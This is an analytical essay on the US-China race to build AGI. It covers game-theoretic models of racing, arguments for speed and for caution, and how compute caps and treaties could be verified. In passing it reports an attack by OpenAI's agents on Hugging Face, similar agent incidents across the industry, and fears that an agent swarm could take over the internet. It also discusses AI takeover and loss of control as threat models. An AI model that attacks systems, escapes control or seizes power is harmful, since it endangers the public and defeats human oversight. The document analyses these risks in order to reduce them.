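Abraham and colleagues find that a large enough shared danger makes mutual restraint possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that even an enormous danger will not stop a race once it is under way.

In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and worth *V*, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

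- for the state that deploys first, *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the other state, −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same for both states whichever one leads, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better than following whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. But deployment has a positive expected value only if *πV* is greater than *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region. In this region, states deploy AGI although they expect to lose, because they expect to lose more if their rival deploys it first.

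Suppose that *π* is one half, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. A state will race to deploy AGI if it values AGI at more than 20, although deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 120. At a value of 60, deploying is worth −30 and letting the rival deploy is worth −50, so the state races. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the upper threshold rises to 1,020 and the lower one stays at 20, which widens the range in which states race against their own interests.

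An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument in everyday terms. Nobody would normally build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but a state might if it thought the alternative was certain defeat and the loss of its sovereignty.

Tan contrasts this with mutual assured destruction, under which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the full harm of war weighs against attacking. With the same numbers, but with *π* now as the chance that a first strike succeeds, the prize would have to be worth more than 120 to justify the attack, and more than 1,020 if war were ten times worse.

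The argument depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Tan accepts this, and treats the rival's acceleration as the default in a race that has already begun. Suppose instead that the rival will deploy with probability *r* if the first state waits, and that otherwise nobody does. Deploying is then better than waiting only if

*πV* − *I* > (1 − *r*)(1 − *π*)*D*.

At a value of 60, with *D* at 100, a state should deploy only if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is above 60 per cent. If *D* is 1,000, the chance must be above 96 per cent. The size of the catastrophe therefore deters a state that thinks its rival might reasonably be expected to hold back, and it stops mattering only when *r* is 1.

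Tan's reasoning also fits an uncontrolled AI better than a nuclear war. If one state's AI escapes control, the other state can suffer the consequences whatever it does. A war between them usually requires decisions by both, and a state may make war less likely by staying out of the race. In the earlier illustration, when the rival races, the risk of war drops out of the comparison between racing and staying out entirely only if *u* and *q* are equal.

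The assumption that the loser gets nothing is just as important. In Tan's model, the larger the loser's share of the benefits, the more AGI must be worth before the race to deploy starts. With the numbers above, a 40 per cent share would raise that value from 20 to 100. With an equal split, nobody would gain by going first. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share AGI's benefits, and large deposits that developers would forfeit if they deployed AGI without independent safety certification. A secure second-strike capability might have some of the same effect as sharing. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, the loser would keep its independence, and coming second would be much less frightening.

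Tan considers the model consistent with how the United States and China sped up their AI programmes in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of extinction. But leaders who did not believe the warnings would have done the same, and President Trump's description of such warnings as a "sick conspiracy" suggests disbelief more than a reluctant choice between two catastrophes. The difference matters because better evidence of the danger might persuade a leader who doubts it, but would not slow the race in Tan's model.

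### More players, unequal stakes and second prizes

All the models of states described here treat each country as one decision-maker, but companies build most of the leading systems, and they compete with each other as well as with foreign rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain market size, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Something like the suicide region can therefore appear without any rivalry between governments.

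A company may also give little weight to a war that would mostly harm other people. In the earlier illustration, if whoever sets the pace of development counts only a quarter of the cost, racing remains the best reply to restraint until *u* reaches 20 per cent rather than 5.

Trust is also harder with more countries. In the stag hunt, a state needed to be about 77 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Suppose it has three rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, and that one racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone. The chance that all three hold back is about 73 per cent, which is below the 77 per cent needed with one rival.

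The symmetric payoffs are another simplification. A state with good missile defences might expect to lose 10 in a nuclear exchange when its rival would lose 20. If *u* and *q* are both 0.08, racing alone is worth 3.2 to the protected state, more than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so it races whatever its rival does. The rival would have preferred to hold back, but it has to race in reply. The protected state's lower expected loss therefore leaves both worse off than under mutual restraint, with 1.2 for the protected state and 0.4 for its rival.

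The assumption of a single winner probably affects the answer most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that dominance may require a large lead, and that a rival can stay close by stealing or copying models. Suppose racing alone is worth 3.5 instead of 4, and holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0. Both thresholds for the risk of war then fall by half. With *u* at 0.04 and *q* at 0.10, the original payoffs give a prisoner's dilemma, but with the new ones restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does. A modest change in what people expect the winner to gain can therefore matter as much as a large change in the risk of war.

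### When the two sides disagree about the danger

Governments also have to guess what their rivals believe. Suppose Washington thinks *u* and *q* are both 0.02, while Beijing thinks they are both 0.08. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would hold back if Washington did, but because Washington will race, Beijing races too. Washington estimates its own payoff from the race at 1.6, and Beijing estimates its own at 0.4. Both would prefer mutual restraint, which would give each of them 3.

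Both sides may keep racing even if they agree about the danger, because neither knows that the other agrees. If both privately put *u* and *q* at 0.08, mutual restraint is stable. But if each believes the other's estimate is 0.02, each races because it expects the other to. A leader who plays down the danger in public to sound confident makes this mistake more likely.

In a game of chicken, however, admitting fear can put a state at a disadvantage. A state that thinks a joint race would be far more dangerous than a one-sided one will give way if it is sure its rival will race, so the rival has an incentive to appear unafraid. Suppose both states put *u* at 0.02 and *q* at 0.15, and each sees an 80 per cent chance that the other will back down. Racing then has an expected payoff of 2.68, against 2.32 for holding back. Both therefore race and face a 15 per cent risk of war, which each had thought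 the other would probably avert by backing down.

The two governments may be most likely to disagree about which of them can be trusted with a lead. Suppose both put *q* at 0.15, and each believes that the risk of war would rise by 2 percentage points if it raced alone but by 8 if its rival did. Racing alone is then worth 3.6 to each, holding back while the other races is worth −1.6, and racing together is worth −1, so both race whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma only because each government trusts itself more than its rival. If they agreed that *u*, the added risk when one side races alone, was 0.02, the game would be chicken, and if they agreed that it was 0.08, it would be a stag hunt.

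Tan finds the same pattern in beliefs about AI safety. A state that thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, the "saviour premium". This equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the probabilities that each AGI is safe. If a state gives its own AGI a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 40 per cent, and *D* is 100, the premium is 10. In the earlier example, that offsets the whole downside of deployment, so the state would rush to deploy an AGI of almost no value.

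Tan expects that a limited AI disaster might speed up the race, because the premium grows with *D* and the disaster would make each side more afraid of the other's system. That seems right if each side blames the disaster on its rival's carelessness. If the disaster showed both governments that their own systems were no safer than their rival's, the difference between the two probabilities would shrink, and so would the premium.

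Two governments could both benefit from an agreement without first settling which of them is more trustworthy. In the example where each trusts only itself, mutual restraint is worth 4 more to each than a race between them. But each expects to gain a further 0.6 by racing in secret while the other holds back, so neither can safely rely on a promise it cannot check.

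## The case for speed and the case for caution

A government can use game theory to work out which choice follows from its estimates of the gains and dangers, but not to make the estimates themselves. Writers who want the United States to speed up AI development and those who want it to slow down disagree about many of them, but both groups often assume that superintelligence would let its owner dominate every rival.

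### Getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for speed in a June 2024 essay. Katzke and Futerman quote his claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four assumptions behind this view. Aschenbrenner's argument also requires a fifth, that the race can end without a war, and there is an objection to each of the five.

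1. Superintelligence could arrive soon. Expert estimates differ by decades, and a government that cuts safety today gains little if the prize is 30 years away.
2. Whoever controls it first could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent. James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this. Katzke and Futerman add that the gain in military power would have to be very fast, because a rival could keep up with a gradual one.
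3. A Chinese government with that power would endanger American security and might make authoritarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator inside the United States.
4. China is racing or soon will be. The public evidence for this is thin, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely.
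5. The United States can finish first without a war. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not attack to prevent it.

The more firmly China believes that American superintelligence would neutralise its deterrent, the less likely Beijing is to do nothing while the United States builds it. Aschenbrenner hoped that Washington would use its lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that Washington would first have to intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime, or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. An attempt to disarm China would start a nuclear exchange unless it succeeded almost completely.

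The argument for racing is strongest if China will race whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified in that case, but they find such certainty about China implausible.

### Shortening the uncertain period

In her chapter of a volume she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps makes a case for speed that does not depend on a decisive weapon. She worries most about miscalculation in the long period before AGI. But miscalculation is only one cause of war, and better information would not remove the commitment problem.

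Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race could give governments consistent expectations and a shared understanding of the risks. Speed helps only if it does not raise the yearly risk too much. With invented numbers, a yearly war risk of 0.5 per cent over ten uncertain years adds up to about 4.9 per cent. If racing compresses the same progress into five years, the total is about the same at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, but about 7.3 per cent at 1.5 per cent.

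The race would also have to be open to be safe, but Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy. The volume's editors do not settle whether competitive pressure would make transparency less likely. If it does, governments would move as fast as Kreps recommends without the clarity that was supposed to make that speed safe.

Finally, Kreps describes AGI as "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. Whether better prediction calms a government depends on what is predicted. Both sides could relax if Beijing learned that its submarines would remain hidden for decades, but the most dangerous moment might come if it learned that China would lose its deterrent within a year. Kreps's argument therefore works best if Fearon is right that deterrence will survive.

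### Building a lead and spending it on safety

Another reason Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be well ahead was that it could then give up part of its lead to do extra safety work. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that it is now time to slow down.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives two reasons for caution. He thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July also alarmed him. He fears that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make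 their models safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would confirm that they had.

The plan assumes that extra time would be useful. Amodei thinks it would have helped little in 2023, when models were so weak that studying them for such dangers was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless source of insight, and believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a common argument for speed, that safety researchers need powerful systems to study. Amodei's view partly answers it, since someone who accepted that argument in 2023 could consistently support slowing down in 2026.

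It also assumes that the United States can slow down without losing its lead. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Amodei wants democracies to have a large lead and would protect it by denying China advanced chips, acting against smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Both are possible only if these measures slow China more than pacing slows the United States. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei himself recognises that slowing too much could let China close the gap.

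Whoever holds the lead must also be willing to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. Companies have mixed motives too. The blogger thezvi argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026) that Anthropic's attempt to set an example of responsible development involves racing to superintelligence itself, which encourages others to race. A company could set the same example while in second place.

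Finally, China has to tolerate the arrangement. A lead large enough for the United States to slow down for a year or two might also make Beijing fear for its nuclear deterrent. Washington could reduce that fear by letting China catch up, but then it could not slow down for as long.

### How long is the American lead?

This is largely a question of fact, and the estimates are closer than the political argument suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. That figure is based on release dates, and the article suggests adding about two months because American companies often keep their best models private for longer. Even a nine-month lead would not provide the year or two that Amodei wants if China kept going at full speed.

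But China's speed partly depends on America's. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American advances through distillation, stolen secrets, published research and other means. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would go roughly six months without new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. The newer estimates suggest that this depends on how the United States slows down.

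Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this gives them a lead of about 13 months before accounting for distillation. If every doubling of computing power adds equally to the lead, each adds just over three months, so American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose about a quarter of the lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one, or about ten months on the same scale. Parrack expects this advantage to matter more as AI improves, because computing power will run AI researchers and workers. He also considers how it could shrink, for instance if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not, or if export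 controls failed.

Ordinary safety rules would slow American AI development far less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that current proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. On that estimate, fear of China is a poor reason to oppose the proposals.

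Theft could change all these figures. If Chinese spies could copy the best American model soon after its completion, the United States would have almost no lead to use for safety work, and it would also gain little by racing. Better security would preserve the lead without faster development. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data lost to distillation by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. But better security would also reduce crisis stability, because China has less reason to attack American AI that it can copy.

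### Careless competitors

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose chapter appears alongside Kreps's, thinks speed itself is the danger. He argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that companies are already doing so. Amodei hopes competition can also reward care, through a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. But he accepts that commercial incentives can produce the opposite, and says that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, but less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

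The same carelessness does more harm as AI becomes more capable. Brundage forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable tasks that people do on computers, and that it will make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier. He may be right about the trend even if the date is wrong. AI could also strengthen defences against these attacks. Rendall and colleagues mention proposals to develop defensive uses first, but say more research is needed on whether and how this could work.

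Brundage also warns that a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believed that its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Fear of nuclear retaliation would strongly discourage such an attack. But the warning holds even if attacks are unlikely, as long as a race makes that belief more common. It seems that a race would do so if it made each government both faster and more secretive.

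Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem called the "unilateralist's curse". If ten developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one made the mistake. A 2020 study found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few developers could afford to build superintelligence today, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make it possible on widely available hardware.

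### Why the race may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival, because the case for racing depends on this too. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race would endanger the state that started it.

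A well-informed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and would have reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed.
- The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too large to hide.
- The rival might expect to win, but then the race must be close, and the United States could lose it.

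The weak point is the assumption that governments will learn at the same speed. Washington could grasp the importance of superintelligence first and finish building it while Beijing still doubted its importance. That is the best reply for racing, but relying on it would be risky, because the plan would fail if Beijing changed its mind too early.

A supporter of racing could also reply that no rational state would attack a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman agree that full-scale American retaliation would be as threatening to China as American superintelligence. But they think China might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war, especially if the attack used cyber or conventional weapons. They do not rule out that such an attack could use tactical nuclear weapons.

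The United States would next have to keep control of the AI it had built. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its owner if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman think such an AI would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when they expect the risk of losing control to be highest. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks Amodei why we should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. One possible answer is that a very powerful system might also be obedient, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely that is.

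Even an obedient system would give its controllers enormous power at home, perhaps enough to end the democracy that the race was meant to protect. To illustrate with invented numbers, a state that was sure of finishing first might have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding war, a 70 per cent chance of keeping control of the system and a 70 per cent chance of preserving democracy. If these chances are independent, the state would have only about a 39 per cent chance of avoiding all three disasters.

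These arguments don't show that the United States should hold back alone, since China might then take the same gamble. Katzke and Futerman recommend mutual restraint that each side can verify.

### Several catastrophes at once

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place war among five catastrophic risks, by which they mean risks of at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Besides preventive war, these are:

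- a takeover by AI with goals its makers did not intend
- the use of obedient AI by a person or group to dominate the world
- a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse
- a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, even though each one does what its users want.

The five risks depend on different assumptions, so a reader who thinks nuclear powers will never fight over AI has little reason to dismiss the others. If each independently had a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14 per cent. Removing preventive war would lower it only to about 11 per cent. Doubling each chance to 6 per cent would raise the total for all five to about 27 per cent.

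But the important figure is how much racing adds to this risk. People could gradually hand power to AI even if nobody raced, and a country that held back alone would still face the dangers of its rival's AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing increases several of the risks because it leaves less time for careful development and for society to adapt. If their doubts about dominance are right, the benefit that is supposed to justify the risk is also smaller.

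Rendall and colleagues reduce the case for caution to three dangers: a state that races may lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI it builds. They think losing control could be far worse than the other two, because the winner would suffer as well as the loser. In the 2023 expert survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Power-seeking AI need not be superintelligent or cause a catastrophe, so this figure is not an estimate of the risk of disaster.

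Rendall and colleagues' warning about losing the race is less clearly an argument for caution. A state that races may lose, but it is more likely to lose if it holds back while its rival races. The danger of losing supports restraint only if American restraint makes China less likely to race. They believe it does, because they doubt that China is racing now.

### If superintelligence would not bring dominance

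The most urgent argument for speed and much of the fear of war both depend on the premise that winning the AI race would bring dominance. Without that premise, some of the arguments change much more than others.

| Argument | What remains if superintelligence brings no dominance |
|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: be first | Ordinary economic and military gains, which rarely justify a high risk of war |
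| Kreps: shorten the uncertainty | Most of it, because reaching AGI would show that neither side had lost its deterrent |
| Amodei: use the lead for safety | The need for safety work, with less to lose by falling behind |
| Brundage: competition is careless | The danger from cut corners, but only a mistaken reason to strike first |
| Katzke and Futerman: racing defeats itself | No need for the argument, because the reason to race has gone |
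| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: many risks | Social disruption and gradual loss of power to AI, with less danger of war or world domination |
| Rendall and colleagues: three dangers | Loss of control, though perhaps to a less powerful AI |

If the losers of an AI race could still resist the winner and perhaps catch up, defeat would be much less frightening, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. That would remove the main reason to race, along with some of the most dramatic dangers cited in the case for caution. A country could still want strong AI for a general technological advantage, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from a race to superintelligence.

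However, a false belief in dominance could still cause a war. So if Fearon is right about deterrence, persuading both governments of this would reduce the danger more than his merely being right.

### Ranking the disasters

Better evidence could settle some of the disagreement. Researchers can measure how far behind Chinese models are, and companies can learn how much of their work leaks. China's intentions are harder to establish. But two people who agreed about all these facts could still choose differently if they disagreed about which disaster is worst.

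In an example with invented probabilities, the United States must choose whether to race or hold back, and either policy leaves some risk of each of three disasters.

| Disaster | United States races | United States holds back |
|---|---|---|
| China dominates | 10% | 25% |
| Nuclear exchange | 4% | 3% |
| Loss of control of AI | 12% | 6% |

This example counts Chinese domination as a loss of 1 and a nuclear exchange as a loss of 2. An official who thinks losing control of AI is no worse than Chinese domination expects a loss of 0.30 from racing and 0.37 from holding back, so racing looks better. A colleague who thinks losing control is five times as bad as Chinese domination expects losses of 0.78 and 0.61, and would hold back. Holding back becomes the better choice when losing control is judged more than about 2.2 times as bad as Chinese domination.

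Nuclear war has little effect on this choice, because racing adds only one percentage point to its probability. Even if the first official doubled the loss from a nuclear exchange to 4, racing would still look better. But if racing raised the probability of an exchange to 8 per cent, holding back would be slightly better even at the original loss of 2. Advocates on both sides therefore need to estimate both how much a policy changes the risk of war and how bad the war would be. If superintelligence brought no dominance, the row for Chinese domination would disappear, and holding back would be better under any ranking of the other two disasters.

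The ranking also depends on whose losses count. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that it is morally right. The moral claim is true only if the world would be much better off if that nation won. People in countries outside the race might care less than Americans or Chinese do about which superpower comes first, but a large nuclear exchange or an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill them too.

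### The dilemma of persuasion

Leaders' disbelief in superintelligence may make a preventive war less likely, but Rendall and colleagues point out that it also leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Researchers who convince a government that AI could be decisive may therefore make it more cautious, as they want, or may prompt it to join a race or launch an attack.

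Much depends on exactly what the government comes to believe.

| What leaders believe about superintelligence | Their own programme | A rival's programme |
|---|---|---|
| It is distant or unimportant | Build AI for ordinary uses | Little reason to attack |
| It is decisive and controllable | Race | Strong reason to stop it |
| It is decisive and probably uncontrollable | Hold back | Strong reason to stop it if the rival continues |

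Warnings about AI usually describe both its power and its danger, but leaders may accept only the part about power. The New Indian Express quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. A leader who believes this and thinks American engineers can control the AI they build has a strong reason to race.

Even if leaders are also convinced of the danger, the risk of war remains. A government that expects a rival's AI to escape and kill everyone has a reason to attack that rival's AI programme, which is why Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed threatening airstrikes on data centres. Persuading only one side could therefore be worse than persuading neither. If Beijing became convinced that superintelligence would be uncontrollable while Washington kept building it, Beijing might stop its own programme and attack the American one. If both became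 convinced, each would have a reason to stop even if it distrusted the other, though each would still want to check that the other had stopped.

The New Indian Express describes a model of a race in which the leader pauses while its rival hurries to catch up. In that model, the rival stops when it decides a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, Amodei should focus more on showing China the evidence of danger. The newspaper complains that his essay spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

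Beijing may not believe a warning from a company that wants to restrict China's access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily, a state-run newspaper, described Anthropic's call for pacing as a coordinated attempt to hold back China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But it also reports that Chinese standards and internet regulators have warned that AI may go beyond human control. Chinese officials might take the danger more seriously if their own experts warned them about it.

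Rendall and colleagues also argue that governments should share methods for keeping AI under control. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing these methods serves the sharing state's own interests. It also signals that the state does not want a race. However, an AI that reliably obeys its owner is also a more useful weapon, so methods for detecting deception or shutting a system down may be safer to share than methods that make it better at carrying out orders.

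Timing also matters. If a rival is a few months from finishing when a government concludes that AI is decisive, the government has little time for anything except sabotage, attack or surrender. A government that reaches this conclusion several years earlier may begin to race, but it also has time to negotiate.

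## Pauses and limits on AI development, and how they could be verified

Governments with enough time to negotiate could agree to slow AI development or to stop it at a fixed point. The United States and China are each unlikely to do either on the other's promise alone, so any proposal has to cover what the parties would limit, how they would check on each other, and how they would respond to violations.

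### The open letter "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want governments to be able to slow AI down later if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

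The signatories worry that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among them that development may have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Dario Amodei signed it several weeks before he published his essay on pacing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi cites a tally in which the signatories were about 4 per cent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division, but a much larger share of the best-known people. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

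Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the letter understates the danger. He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi replies that the wording is deliberately vague so that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is and whether it is time to slow down could all sign.

The signatories also did not specify who would have to slow down, or what would happen to a country that refused. Dean Ball, a signatory who works at OpenAI, thinks it would be enough to begin with the United States and China. The US government can already restrain American companies to some extent. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it.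 But these measures restricted access to finished models, not the training of new ones, and they had no effect on China.

### Caps on training and the MIRI draft

The most concrete proposals limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments would prefer to limit a model's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of such a limit and borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

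Scher and colleagues, at MIRI, have written a much more detailed draft agreement. It would set these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |

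The ban would apply to models smaller than many that already exist. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. People could keep using existing models, and the agreement would exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. It could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

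The draft also restricts research. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without breaking the cap.

Scher and colleagues want every country to join the agreement. They expect that China would soon catch up if the United States paused alone, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. Only countries that joined could buy AI chips. Taiwan could take part without being recognised as a state, just as it accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

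They accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under this plan, that inspections might expose secrets, and that the political will for it does not exist, but they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

### Force against a nuclear-armed violator

Enforcement under the MIRI draft would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage the violator's AI by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military action. Members could take these measures against any country, member or not, and the draft makes no exception for nuclear powers. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues compare the danger from a single superintelligence to that of a "mass thermonuclear exchange".

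This puts Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal in treaty form and adds safeguards he did not describe. A member that attacked would have to explain the attack's purpose publicly, name its targets and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as a provocation.

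The promise not to retaliate matters most when the target has secretly broken the agreement or never joined it, but in those cases it is least reliable. A state that had cheated would already have shown that it breaks its promises, and a state outside the agreement would not have made this one. Scher and colleagues cite attacks on Iraq and Iran as their precedents for using force, but neither country had nuclear weapons. They also mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

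Another problem is that the council running the agreement could act only if every member agreed. Its first members would be the United States and China, so it could not order a surprise inspection in China, or find China in violation, without China's consent. But any member with "credible evidence" could use force on its own, and the council would review the attack afterwards. If the United States suspected China of a violation, the procedures could quickly deadlock and leave each government to rely on its own spies and armed forces. Adding members would not help, since each would have a veto.

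### How inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the computing a state declares is what the state claims, and that the state is not doing more in secret.

**Declaring chips and data centres.** Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to move its AI chips to declared sites and list their types, locations and serial numbers. It would then have to update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The rule would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, and very few individuals own that many.

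**Looking for undeclared sites.** Satellites can photograph large data centres, and the electricity these sites use is hard to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and colleagues say they think a site with 100,000 H100 chips would be easy to find and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres.

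New chips are easier to track than those already in use, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. To trace chips already in use, investigators would have to combine sales records, interviews with technicians and ordinary police work against smuggling. China's growing domestic chip industry will also make tracking harder if Beijing doesn't cooperate.

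**Inspecting sites.** Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site and check whether they are running. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals for similar purposes. For suspected secret sites, the MIRI draft would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's request, and inspectors could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime.

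**Checking what the chips computed.** This is much harder, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. One method is to limit how fast the cables between chips can carry data. With the techniques of 2025, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so slow connections can prevent training while still allowing finished models to run.

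Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. They would then check that the declared work adds up to everything the chips did. If power readings imply that a site did 100 units of work and its owner can explain only 70, inspectors know that 30 are unaccounted for, even without seeing what the chips were doing.

Other devices could record more. A network tap intercepts the data that chips send each other and compares it with what the owner declared. Security features inside a chip could provide the most detailed record by logging the chip's activity. But each government would have to trust that neither the manufacturer nor the other government had tampered with the chip.

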